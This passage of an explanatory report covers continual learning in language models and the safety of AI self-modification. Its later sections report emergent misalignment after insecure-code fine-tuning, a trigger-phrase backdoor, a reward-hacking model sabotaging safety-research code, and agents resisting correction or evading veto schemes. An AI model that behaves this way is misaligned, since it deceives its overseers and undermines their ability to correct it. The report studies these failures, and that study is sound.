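| Ten penguins, each followed by a robin | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.06 |

Training the network on four penguins in a row teaches it about penguins but erases what it had learned about robins. Mixing in robins gives the second weight time to take over, and the network ends up right about both, but it needs twenty examples to learn penguins as well as it would from four penguins in a row.

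A brain has to replay old examples from memory. An AI company usually still has the training data, so it can mix old examples with new ones at any time and discard the result if something goes wrong. The theory explains why a network with shared weights needs interleaved examples, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen gradually while the system is in use.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

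An AI system might match what a person can do on a given day, improve over a long job as an employee would, or stay up to date as the world changes. The billing agent could repair a wrong invoice as well as any programmer and still be no better at the work after six months. It could also improve every week and still have no information about a tax law that took effect in January.

Good measurements exist only for ability on a given day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours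 unreliable with its current tasks, and a March 2026 correction cut its values for recent models by up to 20%.

The models tested on METR's tasks work with frozen weights, so they have come much closer to human performance without any rewiring during use. The improvement from one model to the next came from training that developers did before anyone used the new model.

Time horizons can't settle whether a frozen model keeps pace over a long job. Each task starts afresh, so the chart doesn't show whether a model would do its fiftieth task for the same employer better than its first. Sixteen hours is also only two working days, whereas six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours.

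The people in the comparison are mostly newcomers as well. In METR's 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a small set of issues in METR's own code. That gap roughly measures how much faster people work after months of experience with one codebase. If it held for longer tasks, a maintainer could finish in about one to three hours a task that takes a newcomer sixteen.

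### The case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of continual learning is a huge problem for language models. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and his main complaint was that it did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste and adjusting to them.

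Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. He argues that no notes would be good enough. Models learn his preferences within a session but lose them when it ends. Summaries help only in part. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. If AI progress stopped, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

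The essay rests on one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, and its tasks depend unusually heavily on taste. In a comment on it, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but doubted that humans and AI systems differ in kind in how they do it. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do the same for an AI. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that coding agents usually fail for other reasons.

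In an essay that December, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies wouldn't be training so many separate skills into their models in advance if they were close to building something that learns as people do. This practice is evidence about what the companies have now, but a company might also train skills in advance because teaching a million copies once is cheaper than having each of them learn at work. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was less sceptical about many of Patel's points.

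Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that little or no information usually carries over from one conversation with a language model to the next, while people and animals live in a single stream of experience that lasts for years. A tutoring agent with such a stream could follow a student for months, find the gaps in her knowledge and change how it teaches.

However, Silver and Sutton don't insist on rewiring. In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt "by any means" and give weight changes and in-context learning as two examples. They argue that agents need long experience, and a tutoring agent that keeps a good file on each student might meet that need.

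Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to a patient with Molaison's kind of amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes. Molaison got better at mirror drawing with practice, but a model with frozen weights keeps no skill from practice once the record of it has left its context. The model does have an advantage, since it can read a hundred pages of its own notes in seconds and doesn't misremember them.

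### What can take the place of new connections

Developers have three main substitutes for weights that change during use: a longer context, saved notes, and frequent retraining by the company that built the model.

For facts, the first two work well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a model with seven billion weights on natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its training data ended. With the right Wikipedia article in its context, the model got every detail right in 91% of its answers. The best method they found for training the same facts into the weights reached 89%. The comparison slightly favors using the context, because the researchers always supplied the correct article, while a real agent has to find it. Saved notes can also help with harder work, as MemCoder's gains on real software bugs show.

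*TFGN* (2026), which proposes a new architecture for continual learning, argues that long contexts don't substitute for continual learning at the scales that matter. It points out that leading AI companies keep training their flagship models on batches of about a trillion tokens. A million-token context would hold a millionth of that. But few jobs involve reading a trillion tokens. An employee who read 50,000 words every working day would read about 13 million words in a year, and most of them wouldn't be worth keeping.

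In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the need for self-modification altogether. He argued that people think of learning and competence as one thing because human brains combine them. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. AI systems routinely separate the two, since each released version can be a fixed piece of software. Developing a new capability means building a system that has it, and the system that does the building need not change.

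Drexler also thought that centralized learning would work better than having each agent learn separately. If N agents do similar work and send their experience to a central training program, they can gather the same amount of experience in 1/N of the time one agent would need, and they share the cost of training. For example, a thousand billing agents that each work eight hours a day would produce 8,000 hours of experience daily, or about four working years. The developer could train a new version on all of it, test it and send it to every agent. Drexler's own example was self-driving cars, which improve through updates based on the whole fleet's driving. He expected strongly self-modifying agents to lose their practical value even as they became easier to build.

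If Drexler is right, an individual agent doesn't need to rewire itself, although its developer still has to change the weights. Pooling what agents learn works less well for things only one employer wants. A thousand agents can share what they learn about tax software, but one company's habit of rounding tax on each line would be wrong for many other companies.

An agent can write that habit down in a note. The case for changing the weights of individual agents is therefore strongest for skills that are particular to one workplace and hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what Patel's audience will enjoy. Nobody has shown what share of human work depends on such skills. One could find out by giving the same six months of work to an agent that keeps notes, an agent whose weights change, and a person, and comparing their error rates in the final month.

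### What goes wrong when a network keeps training

Continued training often damages what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it soon lost the ability to add one. The problem persists in language models. According to *TFGN*, a model that has just trained on Chinese text may answer English prompts with Chinese characters, and one just trained on JavaScript may put code into its mathematics. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from use, cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

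One remedy imitates the stable spines of an adult brain. After a network has learned one task, elastic weight consolidation estimates how much that task depends on each weight. While the network learns the next task, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets the others change more freely. The more common remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new, as in the example of the robins and penguins. Replay works, but the old data keeps accumulating, and people who download an open model usually can't get its training data.

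Forgetting may be less widespread inside a model than its behavior suggests. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during further training to see where the forgetting arose. Much of it lay in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. Output embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. A model training on Korean rarely has to produce French words, but the numbers that score those words can still drift.

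A one-line change to the optimizer removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven setups where training was stable, without making the models worse at the new material. The largest model had 12 billion weights. Repairing the affected numbers after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to act while the model learns.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. They scored it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks couldn't lower its score. Its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers. Some units had become stuck at zero for every input, and the training rule can't adjust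 them once that happens.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to fresh random weights so that the network can go on learning. Of these methods, it is the closest to the turnover of spines. It is less clear how much language models need it, because the study used small networks over very long series of tasks, and developers update a language model far fewer times before they replace it.

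### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduce interference by limiting which numbers can change. They replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. Each token activates only a few of these slots, but some slots are useful for nearly everything, such as grammar, and the method has to leave those alone. It therefore scores each slot i with a formula from document search:

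score = (share of this batch's accesses that go to slot i) × log((B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that used slot i. Suppose 5% of the accesses for a new fact go to a slot that only nine reference batches used. That slot's score is 0.05 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.23. A slot that gets 10% of the accesses but appears in 999 reference batches scores only 0.0001. Training changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else unchanged.

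Lin and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, devoting each training step to paraphrases of a single fact. With the sparse method, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. It fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

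The model was small, and its scores on the general questions were low even before the damage. Lin and colleagues concede that looking facts up would be the natural solution to their test. They hope the method will help with skills such as coding, where it is hard to know what to look up, but they haven't tested that. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds the memory to models already trained without it. Forgetting was again small, but the tradeoff between learning new things and keeping old abilities varied by task.

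Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, go further and keep all the original weights frozen. They train small adjustments to the numbers passing through the network. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and each task also gets its own in the deepest layers, which later tasks can't overwrite. They report less forgetting and better overall performance than strong methods based on LoRA.

### Turning context into weights

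Shenfeld and colleagues use what a model can already do with an example in its context. Their method, self-distillation, has one model play two parts:

1. The student sees a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is nearly the same model, sees the question and a worked example from an expert. It gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

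Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student gives a 40% chance to the right software tool and 60% to a wrong one, while the teacher gives 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75, and it reaches zero when the student agrees with the teacher. In practice, swapping the student and teacher in the formula worked better. An example in the context acts like a temporary change to the weights, as Dherin and colleagues showed, and self-distillation makes something like that change permanent.

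The student trains on answers it was already likely to give, so it is less likely to drift. On a test of choosing software tools, training on expert answers moved the model 1.26 units from its original behaviour, while the teacher was only 0.68 units away. The teacher got every problem right, compared with 42% for the model without examples, but it had been shown a correct response to each problem.

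On the natural disasters of 2025, self-distillation did better than the usual ways of training in facts:

| Training | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Copying answers to questions about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might be which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, when no training question had called for such a list. The model also learned three skills in sequence (chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning) without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary training, each skill decayed as soon as training on the next began.

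Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as copying answers, and it doesn't fully prevent forgetting. It also depends on how well a model learns from examples. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary training for a model with three billion weights, but four points better for one with seven billion and seven points better for one with 14 billion. Students sometimes copied the teacher's opening, "Based on the text...", when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues also had trouble teaching a model to reason step by step if it hadn't done so before, so self-distillation seems better at adding skills than at changing how a model thinks. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, criticizes the method for always treating the teacher as fully right, which gives new learning as much influence as possible over old behavior.

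Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem. *CLaaS* describes it as training on the given examples before making a prediction, with no outside feedback. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used it on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. For each puzzle, they trained a small addition to the weights on altered copies of the puzzle's examples. A model with eight billion weights scored 53%, a strong result for its size at the time. The program then discarded the addition, so the model kept its earlier knowledge but retained nothing from the puzzle. *CLaaS* trains on feedback from the model's answers in deployment and rehearses earlier experiences along with new ones, which is much closer to learning on the job.

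### Parts that learn at different speeds

Nested Learning, by Behrouz and colleagues, treats a network and its training program as a set of learning processes, some inside others, that run at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, the paper argues, attention adapts to every token, the layers that hold most of the knowledge never change after training, and nothing runs at a speed in between. Its "continuum memory system" adds those intermediate speeds. One block might update its weights every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand. Fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while slow ones retain knowledge for longer. If a fast block loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one.

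Their model, Hope, combines this memory with a module that learns its own rule for updating itself. By this report's definition, that module performs strong self-modification, although researchers still design the outer training process. None of the other methods discussed here aims for strong self-modification. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote in *Introducing Nested Learning* that the approach was meant to reduce or even completely avoid catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on tasks that included learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar texts. They call the results promising and the designs proofs of concept.

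The comparison with the brain is looser than the paper suggests. Behrouz and colleagues relate their update speeds to brainwaves. But even a slow brainwave repeats at least once every two seconds, while memories may take weeks or longer to settle in the cortex. They also leave aside replay during sleep, although the theory of complementary learning systems depends on it.

### Do the changes have to be local?

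"Local" can describe either the information that goes into a change or the number of connections that change. Brains are local in the first sense as far as anyone knows, but the training of language models is not. In backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, the change to the weight from unit i to a hidden unit j is

Δwᵢⱼ = −η xᵢ f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

The input xᵢ and the sensitivity f′(zⱼ) are available at unit j, but the sum isn't, because it depends on the strength wⱼₖ of every connection leading out of the unit and the error δₖ at the far end of each one. Real neurons have no known way of sending exactly that information backwards.

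Researchers have looked for local rules that work as well as backpropagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can still learn if fixed random numbers replace the wⱼₖ in this sum. But when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried several biologically plausible methods on a large set of photographs in 2018, the methods did much worse than backpropagation. Brains have to learn from local signals. An engineer might accept the same constraint to save energy on special hardware, but these results don't suggest that it makes a system learn better.

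The case for changing few connections is stronger. Sparse memory finetuning altered 500 slots in a million for each fact and did far less damage than training all the weights, though it still used backpropagation to compute the changes. But self-distillation protected old abilities while letting all the weights change, by keeping the model close to its existing behaviour. So a system can avoid most forgetting without limiting changes to a few connections or computing them locally. It needn't learn gradually either, since the sparse method used a single training step for each fact.

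### Models whose weights already change in use

For years, some commercial systems have updated their weights during use, though most of these are not language models. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described a recommendation system that could train on what users had just clicked and pass the new weights to the running service within minutes.

The nearest equivalent among language models is probably Tab, the model in Cursor's code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that it trained the model using people's decisions to accept or reject suggestions as rewards. Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is very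 frequent retraining of the kind Drexler described, since every user gets the same new weights.

No leading general-purpose chat model is publicly known to change its weights as an individual customer uses it. *CLaaS* notes that researchers have built frameworks that train models on people's conversations with agents. A commercial service that kept a separate copy of the weights for every customer would need a great deal of storage, though keeping only small additions to shared weights would solve most of that problem. Testing is harder, because a developer can't examine a million versions that change every day as it would examine one new version before release. Making many small updates also carries risks.

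## Is it safer for a system to change itself in small steps?

Small steps are safer if each one is easy to test, easy to undo and unlikely to affect much beyond the part it changes. Suppose the billing agent is trying to improve its routine for deciding which lessons to save. It could change one line, run last month's invoices through the new version, and restore the old file if errors increased. If it replaced its whole scaffold overnight and errors increased, it would have to search thousands of changed lines for the cause.

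A small step also tends to keep behaviour close to what people have already seen. If a network's output moves by at most L for each unit of change in its weights, a change of size d moves it by at most Ld, so halving the change halves this limit. But a hundred small steps in the same direction can move the output as far as one step a hundred times as large. For a real language model, L may also be so large that the limit rules out very little.

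A small change isn't necessarily a weak one, since altering a single line of the learning routine is still strong self-modification.

### Evolution and revolution

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) contrasts two styles of self-improvement. In evolution, an AI's abilities grow smoothly as it learns, gets more computing power, upgrades modules and writes subroutines. These changes mostly affect the outer parts of the system. In a revolution, the AI replaces its architecture, goal system or main algorithm. It then has to restart or hand over to a new program, and the results are hard to predict.

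When Turchin calls evolution safe, he means safe for the AI. An AI that gained power over people through a long series of reliable upgrades would have evolved safely in this sense.

Turchin also writes that revolutions produce most of the gains, but this doesn't fit his own rough guesses. He guesses that rewriting the system's core would improve it a hundredfold, while learning and extra hardware would improve it by factors of up to millions. If those guesses were right, a cautious AI could get most of the available improvement without a revolution. He still expects a young AI that has to outpace its creators or rivals to risk one, and an established AI to proceed slowly.

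Testing takes up most of the time in either style. Turchin reports that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games against the old version, or about a day on a home computer. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a score of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even result. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still lead by at least that much about one time in six.

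Small steps are easier to undo than large ones, but their benefits are much harder to detect, because the number of games needed to detect an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size. Ignoring draws, a version that wins 55% of its games needs about 400 of them to be two standard deviations ahead, while one that wins 50.5% needs 40,000. Splitting the larger improvement into ten of the smaller ones and testing each would take 400,000 games instead of 400.

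### Precise tools and poor knowledge

The philosopher Peter Suber had a different worry in his 2002 essay *Saving Machines From Themselves: The Ethics of Deep Self-Modification*. He argued that people will probably have precise tools for altering their brains long before they know how to use them, because changing the parts of a brain is easier than understanding it. He thought machines would face this problem sooner, since they can change their code with perfect precision, and he expected some of them to risk mutilating themselves for a deep improvement.

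A tool that allows small, precise changes doesn't make their effects predictable. Anyone with the billing agent's weights file can set any of its 27 billion numbers to any value, but nobody can in general predict what the agent will then do.

One LessWrong reader objected that being able to rewrite a preference precisely is almost the same as understanding what the rewrite will do. That would be true of a tool with a separate control for each preference, but existing tools give access to weights and lines of code, and nobody has mastered working out which of these make up a preference.

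Suber gave the example of a machine that tries to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends. Such a machine might not want to change back, so being able to undo a change is not enough. Another reader suggested that an outside mechanism should reverse every change after a short time, and that older copies of the mind should be able to veto new changes. The same reader then pointed out that a corrupted version could get around this plan by proposing one harmless change after another until the newer copies outnumbered the older ones, and then erasing the older ones.

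### A small edit can have a large effect

Experiments on language models show that a small change can have far-reaching effects. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. It adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix in one layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the altered matrix has about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model's weights.

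In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many such edits in sequence. Their models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at unrelated tasks, then collapsed abruptly. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that even one edit could ruin a model, although this happened with well under 1% of the facts they tried. Later work traced the sudden collapses to an inconsistency in how ROME's published code computed updates, and fixing the code prevented them.

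Damage that built up over many edits was harder to avoid. The AlphaEdit method reduced it by restricting each edit to directions that leave the model's responses to a sample of existing knowledge unchanged. Models edited this way stayed usable through thousands of edits, so the direction of a change can matter as much as its size.

Other small changes leave a model's abilities intact but alter its behavior. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers contained dangerous advice or claims such as that AI should enslave humans. None of the original GPT-4o's answers did. On a broader set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was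 about 6%. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Their controls showed that fine-tuning on code was not the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests gave almost no misaligned replies. The same was true of a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the examples seem to have taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would write them. Another model was trained on examples that had insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't.

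Later studies support this explanation. OpenAI researchers found an internal feature that was active on text about morally dubious characters and became stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored it. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training a single rank-one addition to one layer of a 14-billion-weight model.

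In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely kept the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, much as the security class had done.

A company that fine-tuned an agent on flawed code and then tested only its programming would have missed most of the effects. The change was narrow and easy to reverse, but to discover the problem, someone first had to ask the agent about subjects that the training hadn't covered.

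### How errors add up

If each change independently has a probability p of doing harm, the probability that at least one of n changes does harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system makes a hundred changes, each with an independent 1% risk, the total risk is about 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, each change could carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

Small steps reduce the total risk only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. Suppose one large rewrite has a 20% chance of doing harm, and a system could reach the same result in a hundred steps. If each step has a 0.2% chance of harm, the total is about 18%, hardly better than the single rewrite. The total rises to about 63% if the risk per step is 1%, and falls to about 1% if it is 0.01%.

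Tests reduce this risk. If they catch nine harmful changes in ten and the system reverses them, a 1% risk per change becomes 0.1%, and the risk over a hundred changes falls to about 10%. But real changes are not independent, because a flaw in the tests will let through the same kind of harm every time, and a harmful change to the tests makes later harmful changes more likely to pass.

Harm can also build up without any single bad change. Suppose a system accepts any new version that scores at least 99% as well as the previous one. If a hundred changes in a row only just pass, the system keeps about 37% of its original performance. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would prevent this, as long as someone keeps the original and uses the same tests.

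### Changes that work only together

Some improvements can't be made safely in small steps, because a partial change leaves the system worse off. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a game in which an agent chooses twice between a red button and a green one and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always picks red would double its winnings by changing both choices, but would get nothing if it changed only one. A system that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore stay with red.

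Software often has the same structure. If the billing agent's database stores tax in cents and the invoice program reads it in cents, switching either one to euros makes every invoice wrong until the other switches too. Two mistakes can also cancel each other out, so correcting only one makes the result worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive partly solves this by keeping weaker versions as possible parents, but the system has to build and run them first.

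### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a standard that doesn't depend on the size of a change. His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility function, which is the formula for what it should achieve.
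2. The search program generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
3. When it proves that making a rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing the search, the machine makes the rewrite.

The rewrite may replace everything, including the search program. The proof in step 3 must also account for better rewrites the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement now if waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is the best available choice in this sense, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

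Such proofs are easy in simple cases. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine that it will use for years, the time saved plainly outweighs the time spent making the change, and the machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. But to prove that a new memory routine will lead to fewer wrong invoices, the billing agent would need axioms about customers, tax offices and the behaviour of a network with 27 billion weights. Nobody has such axioms, and a proof based on incorrect ones would give unwarranted confidence in the change.

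Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and Gödel's theorem would still limit one that had unlimited computing power. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to pass over improvements it couldn't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much about those improvements either. But people adopt many changes on evidence short of proof, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

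Small steps are likely even here, because Schmidhuber expects the benefit of a limited rewrite to be easier to prove than that of a total one. He imagines a machine controlling an agent whose fridge is empty half an hour before the shops close. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that the agent should leave now and that the details can be planned later.

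### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A harder problem arises when a rewrite changes the part that makes later decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem of how an agent can trust the agents it creates, and those they create in turn, to keep goals like its own. An agent "tiles" if it passes its important properties on to its successors, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

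Suppose a parent and its successor both use a formal system T and take an action only after T has proved it safe. The parent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a successor that is worth building will think of things the parent hasn't. It therefore needs a general guarantee, which for any action b has the form

if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

Although this sentence about b looks harmless to anyone who trusts T, T can prove it only if T can also prove outright that b is safe. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If T could prove the sentence for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including one that destroys the agent. A reliable T therefore can't give the parent its guarantee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

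A parent can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor. If the successor uses T, the parent uses T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable. The successor must then give its own successor a system weaker than T. Each generation's system is slightly weaker than the last, so a parent with ten extra levels of strength could approve ten generations before its descendants had no levels left.

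The obstacle affects agents that demand proof, but Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch the first results on how such agents might tile. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

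The assumptions are strong, and one is that the environment rewards agents only for what they do, not how they think. In a simple version of the result, the agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, so it never has to trust a later self to work anything out. Another version assumes there are no traps like the game with the buttons, an assumption Demski and colleagues consider far too convenient. They then try assumptions that let the agent reason about its own later decisions. These proofs also depend on small steps, since one of the assumptions allows each self-modification to change the response to only one situation and forbids it to trigger another self-modification.

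Relying on probability removes the logical obstacle, but the risk of error again builds up over generations. A parent that is 99% sure its successor is sound can go ahead, but if every generation has the same doubt and the doubts are independent, the chance that the first hundred successors are all sound is only 37%.

### Can testing replace reasoning in advance?

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed over how much of this matters in practice. One side doubted that powerful AI systems would work by maximising an explicit utility function. If they don't, a bad change will usually make a system less competent without turning it against people, and the system can notice this and undo the change. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, still learned to play well despite a bug that penalised it for reaching level 25. A careful AI could also test each change on a copy of itself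 before adopting it.

The other side answered that some changes affect the part of the system that notices problems, and gave EURISKO as an example. They also worried that an AI could judge each change worthwhile even though its general policy of accepting such changes leads to disaster. One commenter compared this to a civilisation or a spacecraft that has to survive for a billion years, and thought that only reasoning in advance could make a system reliable enough. The first side replied that nobody steers for a billion years by working everything out at the start, and that an intelligent system would keep checking and correcting its course.

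They nearly agreed that their dispute was over whether judging a change to oneself takes a complicated theory that an AI may not realise it lacks. Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides. It contradicts the idea that a bad change mainly lowers competence, because the models could still write code and converse fluently. But Betley and colleagues discovered it by testing, without a theory that predicted it. The version with a trigger phrase is more troubling, because it almost never showed its misalignment when asked ordinary questions.

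Testing is most useful for failures that are common enough to appear in the test and mild enough to survive. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand. That rate might be acceptable if a failure means a rounding error in a tax calculation, but not if it could mean an agent deleting the company's accounts.

### Do goals survive self-modification?

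One might expect an AI to protect its goals through any number of changes to itself. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will avoid changing its goal, because a future self with the same goal makes that goal more likely to be achieved. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of this claim for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain.

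In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that the claim depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 from its next move onwards, and counts each later reward at 90% of the one before. Continuing to play is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it makes the replacement, its future self won't care about chess and might average only 0.1. Three kinds of agent would evaluate the replacement differently:

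| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of the replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 10 | Makes the replacement |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | Is indifferent, and may make it by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking its changed behaviour into account | 1 | Declines |

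The figures are illustrative, but the results hold generally. The realistic agent keeps its goals because it predicts how a modification will change its behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. Unlike the earlier proof, theirs doesn't require a strict gain, so it holds even if the agent breaks ties at random. They admit that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition.

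A realistic agent isn't necessarily safe for people. If its designers got the utility function wrong, it will resist their attempts to correct the error. If they wanted it to keep learning what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins, since that leaves the agent's utility function unchanged.

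Goals could change by accident too. Turchin expects that an AI with a new architecture will have to encode its goal in a new form, and might make a mistake. It wouldn't correct the mistake, because the mistaken goal would now be its goal.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real system chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much value an agent could lose in the worst case if it had a small flaw. One kind of agent has the right goals and beliefs but sometimes picks an action that is worse than the best by up to ε. After t steps, it may have modified itself so badly that its loss from then on is as large as

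ε/γ^(t−1)

up to the most that any agent could lose, 1/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before (0.9 in the chess example).

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A modification that will do great damage 500 steps from now seems almost harmless today, so it falls within the error the agent allows itself. The table uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the largest possible loss 100.

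| Flaw | Worst case at step 1 | At step 500 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly imperfect choices | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Slightly wrong goals | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents whose only flaw is wrong knowledge, because their losses don't grow over time. But with these numbers, an agent with a 1% error in its beliefs can lose nearly everything from the first step, whether or not it can modify itself.

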